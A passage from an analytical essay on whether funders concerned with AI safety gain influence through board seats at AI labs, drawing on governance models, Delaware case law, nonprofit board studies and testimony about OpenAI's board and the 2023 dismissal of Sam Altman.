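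The result holds because the gain from advice does not depend on the board's independence, while the expected loss of control grows in proportion to it. If b is large enough, the chief executive tells the board nothing once its independence exceeds a threshold. For example, suppose good advice is worth 10 to the chief executive and the expected loss of control from telling a fully independent board is 25. The threshold is then 10/25 = 0.4, so the chief executive would tell a board at 0.3 everything and a board at 0.5 nothing.

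In the model, shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board. This doesn't carry over directly to a safety funder, because the model's shareholders want the most valuable project, while a safety funder may care mainly about preventing a few terrible ones. The funder might accept worse information in exchange for a board more willing to step in, although the board can only act on dangers it hears about.

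The sharp threshold comes from the simplifying assumptions that there is a single decision, that the board acts as one person, and that it can't punish the chief executive for silence, partly because directors may not know what they should have heard. Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that it would be difficult to test how much managers tell their boards. The general tradeoff still seems realistic, and it applied to Karnofsky. He was supposed to help oversee OpenAI's safety work and planned to learn about it through friendly weekly visits. If he had become a determined opponent of the leadership, people might have become more guarded with him. But managers may have less reason to hide things from one strict director on a friendly board than from a strict board, because the friendly directors can easily outvote the strict one.

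Adams and Ferreira suggest separating the people who advise the chief executive from those who can overrule the executive. Several European countries do this with two boards, and a committee can partly separate the roles within a single board. OpenAI now has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor. Inside Philanthropy reports that Kolter is the only OpenAI Foundation director without a vote on the company's board, which he attends as an observer. His Banzhaf score there is zero, but he can use the information he gets from attending on the Foundation's board, where he does vote.

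### What a director has a right to see

A director who suspects that managers are holding something back can demand to see it. In *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery repeated that directors' rights to information are "essentially unfettered". These rights generally cover even the confidential advice that lawyers give the board. OpenAI's original bylaws also let every director examine its books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job.

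The court recognizes three exceptions to a director's right to see the board's legal advice. The director may have agreed in advance to see less. The board may openly set up a special committee without the director, and that committee can withhold its own lawyers' advice. The board may also withhold advice once the director and the company are so clearly opposed that the director can't reasonably expect the board's lawyers to be acting for the director too. A safety-minded director may therefore lose access to some of the board's information during a serious fight with the company, when it would be most useful.

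Enforcing a director's right to information can also take a lawsuit. In the 1990s the Dutch airline KLM had a contractual right to designate directors at Northwest Airlines. Northwest's board met without notifying KLM's designees and discussed a defensive plan aimed at KLM. In 1997, almost two years after the meeting, a court ordered Northwest to hand over the information. KLM knew what to ask for, but a director who has never heard of a new model or a worrying test result won't request the records.

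### What the director may tell the funder

A director owes care and loyalty to the organization, even if a funder designated them and pays their salary. Loyalty includes keeping the organization's secrets. Delaware courts have made an exception for some investors, and the 2024 case shows the limits of that exception.

Funds controlled by the investor Carl Icahn owned about 1.4% of Illumina, a gene-sequencing company. They nominated Andrew Teno, who worked for another Icahn company, and the stockholders elected him to the board. Teno then gave Icahn and his affiliates confidential and legally privileged information, which the funds used to sue Illumina's current and former directors. The Court of Chancery struck that information from the complaint.

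Under earlier Delaware cases, a director may share confidential information with a stockholder if the stockholder designated the director, either under a contract or because it had enough votes to do so, or if the director controls the stockholder or owes it a fiduciary duty, as the manager of an investment fund does. Judges have explained the second condition by pointing out that a fund manager has only one brain and can't keep what they learn on the board from the fund. Teno met neither condition. Weinstein, Richter and de Wied (2024) stress in *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists* that nominating someone who then wins an election is not the same as having a right to designate them. Teno had also agreed to a code of conduct that prohibited sharing confidential information.

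An investor who properly receives such information still can't share or use it freely. Receiving it also makes the investor an insider for trading purposes, and the court thought most activist investors would prefer not to receive it for that reason. A safety funder with shares in a listed lab would have the same problem.

Karnofsky's position resembled that of the fund managers, since he ran Open Philanthropy and could hardly forget what he had heard at OpenAI when making grants. But the Delaware cases concern stockholders, and Open Philanthropy was a donor to a nonprofit with no stock, so it is unclear whether a court would have treated it the same way. Muehlhauser's position at Anthropic looks closer to Teno's, because he was an Open Philanthropy employee and nothing public shows that Open Philanthropy had a right to designate him as a director. Without such a right or Anthropic's permission,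 he was probably not allowed to share what he learned, even with colleagues who worked on AI risk.

On the information test, the funder therefore gains most when it sends the person who makes its decisions. That person can act on confidential information without telling anyone. An employee needs the lab's consent to share it with the funder, and a lab that consents may have little to hide.

### How a nonprofit's mission changes the duty

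In an ordinary company, a director who wants to delay a profitable product has to explain how the delay serves the stockholders. A nonprofit's director owes loyalty to its purpose. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation dedicated it to funding AI research and technology that would benefit the public, and ruled out private gain. *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023, contrasted the duty of OpenAI's directors to represent "humanity" with the usual practice of representing financial backers. A director who honestly believed that a model was dangerous could vote to hold it back even if every investor objected.

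However, a broad mission rarely determines which decision a director must make. The same certificate committed OpenAI to releasing technology as open source "when applicable", so a director who favored rapid release could cite it too. It allowed both directors to follow their own judgment and required neither to be cautious. The mission-only duty that now covers safety and security decisions at the for-profit company is narrower, and Not For Private Gain considers it the most important of the 20 concessions the two attorneys general obtained.

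The duty also applies when the funder's interests differ from the lab's. If Open Philanthropy had wanted OpenAI to help one of its other grantees, Karnofsky would have had to ask whether that served OpenAI's purpose. A serious enough conflict between the two can require a director to stay out of a decision or to resign.

### How a director can lose the seat

OpenAI's original bylaws gave a director almost no protection against removal. The directors were also the organization's only members, and the members elected the board every year and could remove any director with or without cause. A majority could do this by written consent, without a meeting or notice. If those rules still applied in 2018, the three founders could have removed Karnofsky on their own.

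The bylaws that OpenAI sent to the attorney general reserved no seat for a donor. They arrived in August 2017, five months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant, but they may have been out of date, since the form filed with them doesn't list Karnofsky as a director. The bylaws therefore may not show whether Open Philanthropy ever got a right to a seat.

California gives designated directors firmer protection at nonprofits incorporated there. *AB 1233* (2009) confirms that a nonprofit's articles or bylaws can let a particular person designate and remove directors. Under *Corporations Code section 5222*, nobody else can remove a designated director without cause unless the designator agrees in writing. In a nonprofit without members or designators, a majority of the directors can remove a director without cause. OpenAI is based in California but incorporated in Delaware, so Open Philanthropy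 would have had to negotiate similar terms.

Even under the California rule, a funder can lose its rights. The right to remove normally ends if the designator dies or ceases to exist. If the designated director is removed and the bylaws provide no way to designate a replacement, the law treats the whole provision as repealed. A funder could lose its seat this way if it reserves the seat for one named employee, so it is safer to reserve it for whomever the funder chooses.

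A designation right is also weaker if the funder shares it with other investors. In one Delaware case, two venture capital funds shared such a right with other investors in FairXchange, and the funds' manager, Ira Weiss, represented them on the board. Weiss disagreed with the other two directors about how to respond to an offer for the company. The other investors who shared the right then removed him, and the company was sold. The funds later won access to the legal advice Weiss had been entitled to see as a director, but they didn't get the seat back. A safety funder that shares a seat with ordinary investors could lose it in the same way if it objects to something they want.

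### Why outsiders can't check whether a seat worked

Evidence for the decision test would usually come from board minutes, early drafts and the director's own recollections, which are all confidential. One participant in an online discussion of the 2017 grant recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to positive changes, which a nondisclosure agreement prevented the employee from describing. This secondhand account may well be true, but an outsider would hear much the same thing about a seat that had achieved very little and left everyone on good terms.

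The funder may not be able to judge much better. In Open Philanthropy's planned reviews, Karnofsky was the person best placed to say what had changed at OpenAI, and he would have been assessing his own work. His colleagues could have questioned him, but they would have needed OpenAI's consent to examine its minutes.

Lawsuits sometimes bring these facts out. Fortune (2026) reported that jurors in Musk's case against OpenAI heard from Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, about the decision to dismiss Altman. But people usually go to court over relationships that have broken down, so trials reveal far more about failed confrontations than about successful persuasion. If Karnofsky once privately talked Altman out of a risky project, probably no document records it.

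## What studies find when funders sit on boards

Board discussions are confidential, so researchers have mostly studied what funders achieve as directors by interviewing the people involved or comparing many organizations statistically. None of the studies below covers an AI lab. They suggest that involved funders often help an organization raise money and grow. They offer much less evidence that a funder on the board can get an organization to give up money for the sake of its mission. The closest evidence comes from a few dozen small lenders in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, and a later, larger study didn't find the same pattern.

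### What grantees say about involved funders

Letts and Ryan (2003), in *Filling the Performance Gap*, studied six funders that work unusually closely with the charities they support: two independent foundations, two community foundations and two corporations. They call this approach high-engagement funding. Many people call it venture philanthropy, although four of the six funders avoid that term. Letts and Ryan interviewed 43 of the funders' 116 grantees, alone or in groups, and collected surveys from 71. The grants ranged from $30,000 to $600,000 and made up 2.5% to 55% of a grantee's budget.

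Most grantees found the relationship effective and satisfying. The head of a job-training charity thought it would have grown by $250,000 a year without the funder's help, instead of $1.5 million. Another charity, which trains people with psychiatric disabilities, restructured and fired four people within about eighteen months. Its director said the changes were needed and that the funder had forced the charity to act. By this account, the funder changed a decision, though the director seems to have agreed with it.

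Grantees put little value on the funders' formal training programs and much more on informal advice and reliable annual funding. Some also felt able to push back. One director, unhappy with the executive a corporate funder had assigned to the charity, complained to the funder's chief executive and got a replacement.

But pressure could also make grantees less honest. One admitted, "We lied to them (the funder); we told them what they wanted to hear." Others reassured a demanding program officer just to ease the pressure. These are anecdotes, and they concern outside funders rather than directors, but they fit Adams and Ferreira's prediction that managers will tell a strict overseer less.

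Relationships went worst when the funder and the grantee wanted different things. A community foundation recruited a youth organization to help improve several distressed neighborhoods, but the two gradually discovered that they cared about different goals, and neither gave way. The youth organization's leader stopped worrying about the foundation's ideas and did what was necessary to get the money. A safety funder could easily end up in this position with a lab that had stopped sharing its concerns, and a lab has far more ways to replace a funder's money than a youth organization does.

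Letts and Ryan advised funders to meet the whole board at important moments, such as a grant renewal, but warned about joining it. A funder who becomes a director may put protecting its investment ahead of the organization's wider interests. The other directors may also defer to the funder, which leaves the board with less real discussion.

Letts and Ryan's study has no comparison group, and most of the relationships had lasted more than seven years, so grantees who disliked the arrangement may already have left. Four of the funders didn't accept unsolicited proposals, partly to find grantees who shared their goals. Letts and Ryan found no convincing exit strategy in any of the relationships, so their interviews offer little evidence on whether a funder's influence lasts after its funding ends.

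### What funders say

*Advancing Good Governance* (Hedge, Nico and Fox, 2009) reports interviews with people from 54 grantmaking institutions. BoardSource, which promotes better nonprofit boards, and the consultancy FSG ran the project jointly. The researchers interviewed no grantees and measured no results. Two of the foundations interviewed also paid for the project, so some enthusiasm is unsurprising.

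Even so, the funders recognized that grantees may hide weaknesses for fear of losing money. They had also seen grantees take them too seriously. Bruce Karmazin of the Lumpkin Family Foundation said an organization might act on a remark the foundation never meant as advice. A funder can therefore have plenty of influence over what a grantee does without learning what is going on there.

Some of these funders found directors for their grantees. The Robin Hood Foundation in New York placed more than 60 people a year from its network of donors. Amy Houston, who ran its management assistance, said that grantees asked for "another and another". Capital One, a financial company, had placed more than 100 of its executives on charities' boards since 2006 and put its success rate at 90%. That figure reflects whether the placements worked out and doesn't measure what the executives achieved.

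Robin Hood's arrangement differed from the one Letts and Ryan warned about, which may explain why its experience seems to contradict them. Robin Hood suggested candidates and left the vetting to the charity and the candidate. The charity got a well-connected director it had chosen itself, which is much more comfortable than having a funder's employee on the board to watch over a grant.

In Flint, Michigan, the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation and other funders paid to strengthen local nonprofits. Kimberly Roberson of the Mott Foundation said some early gains disappeared when executives left, because the boards were too weak to manage the change. The foundation then started a separate program for boards.

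### Major donors as directors

Statistical studies can include organizations where the relationship went badly, as long as those organizations still report their results. But research on nonprofit boards is fairly limited. *University Boards and Performance* (Harris, 2011) quotes a 2007 review by Stone and Ostrower, who were "still unable to say whether or how boards make a difference".

Callen, Klein and Tinkelman (2003), in *Board Composition, Committees, and Organizational Efficiency*, found that nonprofits with major donors on their boards tended to be more efficient. Efficiency in this kind of research usually means spending less on administration and fundraising relative to programs. Their explanation was that donors have a reason to check how an organization uses their money, and a board seat lets them do it. The study shows a correlation, which could also arise if efficient charities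 attract major donors more easily.

Harris surveyed the chief financial officers of nonprofit colleges and universities and got 554 usable responses. Colleges with more major donors on their boards kept more of their students, admitted students with higher SAT scores and grew faster, even after Harris controlled for other differences. They also received more in contributions, but Harris reports that link only from comparisons without controls. Many respondents skipped questions, so some analyses used far fewer than 554 colleges. An obvious alternative explanation is that successful colleges produce rich graduates who later give money and become trustees.

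O'Regan's *Does the Structure and Composition of the Board Matter?* finds some evidence that executive directors of New York City nonprofits use their power to steer boards toward fundraising and away from monitoring. If they do, an executive might welcome a donor to the board because the donor will be too busy raising money to ask difficult questions. This conflicts with Callen and colleagues' explanation for their result, though both could be true of different organizations.

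### Microfinance, where money and mission can conflict

Microfinance institutions lend small sums to people whom ordinary banks don't serve. They try to reach poor borrowers and cover their own costs, but these goals can conflict because very small loans are expensive to manage. Researchers can therefore test whether having donors on the board is associated with more of one and less of the other, which they can't do if they measure only growth or efficiency.

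*Governance and Performance of Microfinance Institutions in Central and Eastern Europe* (Hartarska, 2005) combines three surveys covering 1998 to 2002. The main results on board membership come from 35 to 41 lenders, depending on the outcome, with an average of two or three yearly observations each. The paper estimates how performance changes when a member of a particular group joins a typical six-person board in place of a director of a type that has no effect on performance.

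The table shows the results of that calculation for Hartarska's coefficients. The first outcome is the share of a lender's costs that its revenue covers, which averaged 92%. The last is the average loan size as a percentage of the country's GDP per person, where a lower percentage means poorer clients.

| Replacement director | Costs covered | Active borrowers | Average loan relative to GDP per person |
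|---|---|---|---|
| Donor representative | −20 points | −30% | −37 points |
| Person with financial skills | +18 points | No clear change | No clear change |
| Client of the lender | +27 points | No clear change | +80 points |
| Local businessperson | No clear change | +42% | No clear change |
| Woman | No clear change | +49% | −58 points |

(Hartarska's text gives 25 points and 35% for the first two donor figures. The coefficient implies 20 points, and 35% is the unconverted logarithm.)

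Organizations with more donor representatives on their boards tended to have poorer clients and weaker finances, roughly as one would expect if the donors cared more about poverty than about breaking even. Those with financially skilled board members tended to have stronger finances. Those with clients on their boards also tended to have stronger finances, but they made larger loans to richer borrowers, so putting clients on a board may not protect the poorest of them.

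The donors' apparent success is less impressive in practice. The average loan in the sample was 425% of GDP per person, so a fall of 37 percentage points is only about 9%. A lender with 1,000 borrowers would end up with about 700, with slightly smaller loans on average. A donor who wanted to reach as many poor people as possible might well have preferred the original board.

These lenders also may not have given anything up. Hartarska suggests that donor representatives may bring in "easy money" and so weaken the incentive to cover costs. If so, donations replaced the income the lenders no longer earned from borrowers. Open Philanthropy could perhaps have done something similar for OpenAI in 2017, but no safety funder could replace the revenue of a large AI company today.

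The exact numbers may not be reliable. The link between donors and the number of borrowers is significant only at the 10% level. Some of the other estimates also look too large to be the effect of one director, such as the number of borrowers increasing by half when a single director is replaced with a woman. More likely, lenders with more women on their boards already differed in other ways, and the same could be true of lenders with donors on theirs.

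Mersland and Strøm (2008), in *Performance and governance in microfinance institutions*, used a much larger sample of 278 lenders in 60 countries. They took their data from rating agencies, which they considered more reliable than questionnaires. They report that no group of stakeholders on the board, including donors, improved either financial performance or outreach. However, they mention this in only one sentence, cite unpublished data and give no estimates.

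The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both are consistent with donor directors failing to improve a lender's finances, but they conflict over outreach. Hartarska linked donor directors to poorer clients, while Mersland and Strøm found no improvement. Only 9% of the lenders in Mersland and Strøm's larger study, or about 25, had a donor on the board, so a moderate effect would have been easy to miss. In Hartarska's sample, donors held about 18% of board seats. The larger study also covers lenders that had chosen to be rated, often to get better access to funding, and it usually treats the board as constant over several years because the rating reports described it only once.

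It seems plausible that donors on a board can shift an organization somewhat toward its mission. But the best evidence for this is one small study whose result has a natural alternative explanation, and the larger study does not support the claim.

### When business executives join charities

The largest recent study of nonprofit boards is about business executives, many of whom are also potential donors. In *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards*, Wang and Elfenbein (2026) used US tax filings from 2010 to 2021 to find 5,442 charities that added an executive to their board after at least two years without one. They matched each to a similar charity that added a director, but no executive, in the same year. They compared how the two groups changed from the two years before the appointment to the appointment year and the two years after.

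Contributions rose about 12% more at the charities that added an executive, and total revenue about 10% more. Spending on fundraising rose about as fast as contributions, so much of the gain may have come from trying harder to raise money. Government grants didn't clearly change. The charities also spent more on programs and paid their top employees more, while the share of spending that went to programs stayed about the same.

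Charities that added an executive became 16.5 percentage points more likely to revise their mission statement. The new wording was usually close to the old, and the average statement moved 3% to 4% away from the original on a computer measure of similarity in meaning. New programs became only slightly more common, by 1.4 percentage points. Obvious changes of purpose were therefore rare, but an organization's priorities can change while its mission statement stays almost the same, and tax filings would not show that.

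Among the charities that added an executive, those that changed their mission statements didn't raise less money afterwards. This might seem reassuring, but Wang and Elfenbein's own model shows why it says little about the original donors. In the model, a donor's view of how much good a dollar does depends on

θ − κΔ,

where θ is how effective the donor thinks the charity is, Δ is the distance between its mission and the one the donor prefers, and κ is how much the donor minds that distance.

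Suppose a new director raises θ from 10 to 12 but moves the mission one unit from what two existing donors want. A donor with κ = 1 now values a dollar at 11 and gives more, while a donor with κ = 5 values it at 7 and gives less. If the first donor is richer, total contributions rise even though the donor who cares more about the mission is worse off. A safety funder is likely to resemble the second donor, so total revenue can't show whether the funder got what it wanted.

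The 12% figure may also overstate an executive's effect. Wang and Elfenbein counted only executives who stayed on the board into the year after their appointment, which leaves out those who quit or fell out with their colleagues almost immediately. The increase in contributions also began in the year the executive joined. A well-connected executive may have started donating and soliciting donations right away, or the charity may have already been preparing to raise more money and recruited the executive as part of that plan. Wang and Elfenbein saw no sign that the two groups had been diverging beforehand, but they acknowledge that unobserved differences could remain.

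### Venture capital investors

Research on venture capital has better methods, partly because investors' deals leave detailed records. Lerner (1995), in *Venture Capitalists and the Oversight of Private Firms*, studied when investors join the boards of biotechnology companies. If investors are there to supervise managers, they should become more involved when supervision matters most, such as around a change of chief executive. Lerner found that boards added an average of 1.75 venture capitalists between funding rounds when the chief executive changed, compared with 0.24 otherwise. The number of other outside directors stayed about the same.

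This is good evidence that investors use board seats for oversight and that they step in at difficult moments. It doesn't show that they caused the change of chief executive or that the company did better as a result. Lerner also found that investors with an office within five miles of a company were about twice as likely to sit on its board as those more than 500 miles away, so travel evidently affects how involved an investor becomes.

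*The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) uses new direct airline routes to test whether investors' involvement improves company performance. A new route lets investors reach some of their companies more quickly. They chose those companies before the route existed, so it can't have influenced the choice. If the companies then do better than comparable ones whose investors' travel times stayed the same, the likely reason is that their investors became more involved.

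Companies that became easier for their investors to reach produced about 3% more patents, and each patent received about 6% more citations. They also became more likely to go public or be acquired. In an accompanying survey, almost 90% of venture capitalists said that direct flights increased their contact with companies. The estimates also account for changes in the local economy, because airlines might add routes to cities that are already booming.

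This study comes closest of these to showing that an involved funder changes results, but it measures the effect of easier visits rather than of holding a seat. That makes Karnofsky's plan for weekly visits look sensible, although founders may listen politely to a visitor who lacks a venture capitalist's powers and then do less about what they hear. The outcomes measured, patents and profitable sales, are also ones that founders usually want as much as their investors do.

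### Why funders and successful organizations find each other

The main problem with most of this evidence is selection bias. Funders tend to join the boards of organizations they already like, and organizations tend to recruit board members who already support them. Comparing boards with and without funders therefore partly measures which organizations funders chose.

Comparing charities with and without donors on their boards can be misleading if donors tend to join well-run charities. In a made-up example, 50 of 100 charities are well run and score 80 on some measure of performance, while the other 50 score 40. Donors join the boards of 40 well-run charities and 10 badly run ones, then do nothing. The charities with donors on their boards average 72 ((40 × 80 + 10 × 40) / 50), and the others average 48. A researcher who couldn't observe how well each charity was run might credit the donors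 with the 24-point difference.

Wang and Elfenbein's interviews show that nominating committees often work with a charity's fundraising staff to list candidates from existing donors, members and volunteers. Many charities want people to spend two or three years on a lesser committee before joining the board, but may waive this for someone who promises to be a major donor. One founder said, "My main concern in finding board members is fundraising." The subtitle of a law journal article, *Non Profit Organizations Should Prioritize Governance in Board Selection Decisions* (2022), warns that nonprofits that prioritize money "may pay too much".

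Selection can also make directors look worse than they are. The investors in Lerner's study joined boards when the chief executive was changing, which is often a sign of trouble. Someone making a simple comparison might find that companies with more investors on the board were doing badly and wrongly blame the investors.

Researchers have several ways of reducing the problem. Wang and Elfenbein matched similar charities and followed each over time, which controls for constant differences between them. It doesn't account for a change of plan that leads a charity both to recruit an executive and to raise more money. Both microfinance studies used a random-effects model, which assumes that unmeasured features of a lender are unrelated to who sits on its board. That is a strong assumption if donors prefer lenders founded to serve the very poor. The airline study is more convincing because it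 relies on an event that neither the investor nor the company arranged.

Selection was clearly present in the best-known AI case, since Open Philanthropy already thought OpenAI's leaders shared its values when it made the grant. If OpenAI had made unusually careful decisions over the next three years, that would have been weak evidence for the value of Karnofsky's seat.

### What success means in these studies

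A second problem, which even perfect methods wouldn't solve, is that most of these researchers measured things a safety funder may want a lab to have less of. Suppose a director persuades a lab to hold back a model for six months, and this costs the lab 5% of its annual revenue. The funder may consider the seat worth many times what it spent to get it. In a study of revenue, the delay would count as a 5% loss, and a director who persuaded the lab to release the model early would appear to have done very well.

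Efficiency has a similar weakness as a measure of restraint. A charity that spends 90% of its budget on programs is efficient by the usual measure, whether or not the programs are wise. At an AI lab, training a more dangerous model would presumably count as program spending, while an outside review might well count as overhead. Patents and enrollment growth are no better, because they measure how well an organization does what it already set out to do.

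Growth is relevant to safety because a lab with more money can hire more safety researchers and may be able to afford a delay that would bankrupt a weaker competitor. Open Philanthropy also wanted to influence a lab at the frontier, and a lab that stops growing won't stay there. But these are reasons for a funder to help the lab succeed in general, which any competent investor could do.

Different kinds of study fairly consistently link closer funder involvement to better results for the organization. Grantees credited involved funders with helping them grow, executives joining boards was associated with higher revenue, and companies whose investors could visit more easily produced more patents. In most of these cases, the funder and the organization wanted the same thing. Where they didn't, there is less evidence, and it is less encouraging. Some of the grantees Letts and Ryan studied told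 funders what the funders wanted to hear, and microfinance studies conflict on whether donors got lenders to serve poorer people.

A proper test would compare how many releases a lab delayed or projects it dropped before and after a safety funder's director left for a reason unrelated to those decisions, such as illness. There are far too few frontier labs and such directors to do this statistically. For now, researchers have to rely mostly on the histories of individual directors, though nobody can be certain what their labs would have done without them.

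## How the safety-minded directors at OpenAI used their seats

OpenAI has the best-documented history of this kind, mostly because of Musk's lawsuit. In 2025 lawyers recorded sworn testimony from the people behind Altman's dismissal, and in May 2026 they played parts of the recordings to a jury, which rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The lawyers also obtained memos, emails and text messages from the time. The witnesses were recalling events from two or three years earlier, and several had since fallen out with Altman or started competing companies. Their testimony mostly concerns 2022 and 2023. For the years when Karnofsky sat on the board, there is little evidence except what he and people close to him said later.

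### Karnofsky's years on the board

The biggest known decision during Karnofsky's time as a director was the creation of the for-profit arm in 2019. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* says OpenAI believed it needed more capital than donors would give, so it set up a company under the nonprofit's control, with safeguards meant to keep the charitable mission first. No public record seems to show whether the board held a recorded vote, how Karnofsky voted, or whether he asked for any of the safeguards.

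Under the new structure, the nonprofit's board kept the power to dismiss the chief executive, and it used that power in 2023. But the structure also let the company give employees shares and accept investment from Microsoft, and the employees and Microsoft helped undo the dismissal. Whatever Karnofsky did in 2019 may therefore have been the most important part of his time on the board, but outsiders can't assess it.

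Karnofsky later discussed the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He also accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare. He was probably pleased with the grant, although in the transcript he says he doesn't look back on it as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". The "don't" appears to be a slip, since the sentence only makes sense without it. He didn't name any decision that the board seat had changed.

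Some supporters of the grant credit the seat with making OpenAI take alignment more seriously. One pointed to OpenAI's 2023 promise to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment over four years. But Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier, and nobody has shown a connection. If the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, and its total computing power quadrupled each year, the promised share would be less than 0.1% of the total by 2027 (0.2 / 4⁴ ≈ 0.0008). In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which did this work (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

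### Whom Toner represented

When Toner joined the board in 2021, OpenAI barely mentioned her earlier job at Open Philanthropy, but its lawyers later gave it much more attention. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, includes questions from OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, its link to Karnofsky, and his marriage to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Eddy seemed to suggest that Toner favored a competitor, which is a different charge from holding a funder's seat.

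Sutskever had served with Toner for two years, but said he had only "vague knowledge" of her link to Open Philanthropy. If Toner represented the funder, she evidently didn't present herself to him that way. Open Philanthropy's published terms also gave it no right to choose Karnofsky's successor. It seems more likely that its seat ended when Karnofsky left, and that Toner was an independent director who shared many of its concerns. If so, her record is better evidence of what a safety-minded director can do than of what a funder can.

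### What the directors say they didn't know

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in November 2018, testified that she had at first been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure. She believed the founders had built it to resist pressure from investors. But the structure would work only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed, and by 2023 she and other directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

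Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised. She testified that she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Zilis testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the launch, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised internally. By 2026 Zilis worked for one of Musk's companies, which is a reason to treat her testimony with caution. But she had sent Altman a warm message after his dismissal, and her account matches Toner's.

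The directors learned by chance that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund. In Toner's account, quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), investors and founders at a dinner asked Adam D'Angelo, a director who also ran the question-and-answer site Quora, about the fund. D'Angelo then emailed the board to ask how it worked, and the directors learned of Altman's ownership from the replies. Altman was supposed to be an independent director, which meant having no financial interest in OpenAI. Zilis was also uneasy about a possible deal with Helion, a fusion energy company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested, because Helion didn't yet have a product.

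The directors also disagreed about who should join them. In 2023 they considered four AI safety experts: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman dragged his feet and generally proposed people with startup experience instead, and that this did a lot to leave the board deadlocked. (Christiano did eventually get a seat, in 2026.)

In April 2023, Altman wrote to the board that D'Angelo should leave because of a conflict of interest. Quora had a product that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own frontier models would disqualify someone, and Quora wasn't training any. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman said instead that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing communication problems. Toner persuaded Altman to talk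 to D'Angelo before doing anything else, and the matter was dropped. She suspected that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove him, since he had become a more active director after seeing a demonstration of GPT-4.

Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo also stopped Altman from donating several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician Altman expected to return to the board. They told him the donation seemed very inappropriate.

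McCauley agreed under questioning that six episodes had contributed to Altman's dismissal. Besides ChatGPT's launch and the stalled search for a safety expert, these were:

- Altman said that the Deployment Safety Board had approved all three of a set of enhancements to GPT-4.
- Altman did not disclose a GPT-4 test in India that had gone ahead without that board's review.
- Altman said that OpenAI's legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need such a review.
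- Altman said that McCauley had told him Toner should obviously leave the board.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave the most direct evidence about a safety review. She testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had exempted a new model from review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel and whose account differed from Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through review. The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, since Sutskever described the same dispute in his memo. If so, the review took place because a manager was suspicious enough to check, without a director having to act.

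Musk's lawyers described the episode as more serious than Murati did. They asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they were paying $1,500 an hour, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. Schizer said a board could not accept such a release, even if the model turned out to be safe. The principle seems right, but by Murati's account the assumption was probably false.

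### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in 2023. He then discussed his concerns with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots.

On the first page of a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against each other. He sent the memo only to those three, using a form of disappearing email. He thought that if Altman found out about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

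Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever checked very little of what she told him. For example, he wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran, for similar behavior. Murati had told him this after a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to Kwon about the safety review. In the memo, he suggested people the directors could talk to, but he didn't know whether any of the directors had. He later said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

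Before he sided with Toner, Sutskever had at one point supported asking her to leave the board. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as he recalled, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to obviously inappropriate for a director and discussed it with Altman. McCauley's opinion of Toner may have mattered so much because, with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever against Toner, one more vote would have made a majority of the six directors.

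### The five days in November 2023

Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on Thursday, November 16, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board. The board had six members, so they needed all four signatures.

The next day, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Toner later said the reason was a pattern of behavior rather than any single event. In her account, quoted by Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. So the directors were not trying to stop a particular model, though several of their complaints were about safety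 reviews.

Murati turned out not to support the decision. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Toner recalled that Murati would not remain interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. In Toner's account, Murati was waiting to see how things would turn out and didn't seem to realize that her own support would have done much to legitimize the decision.

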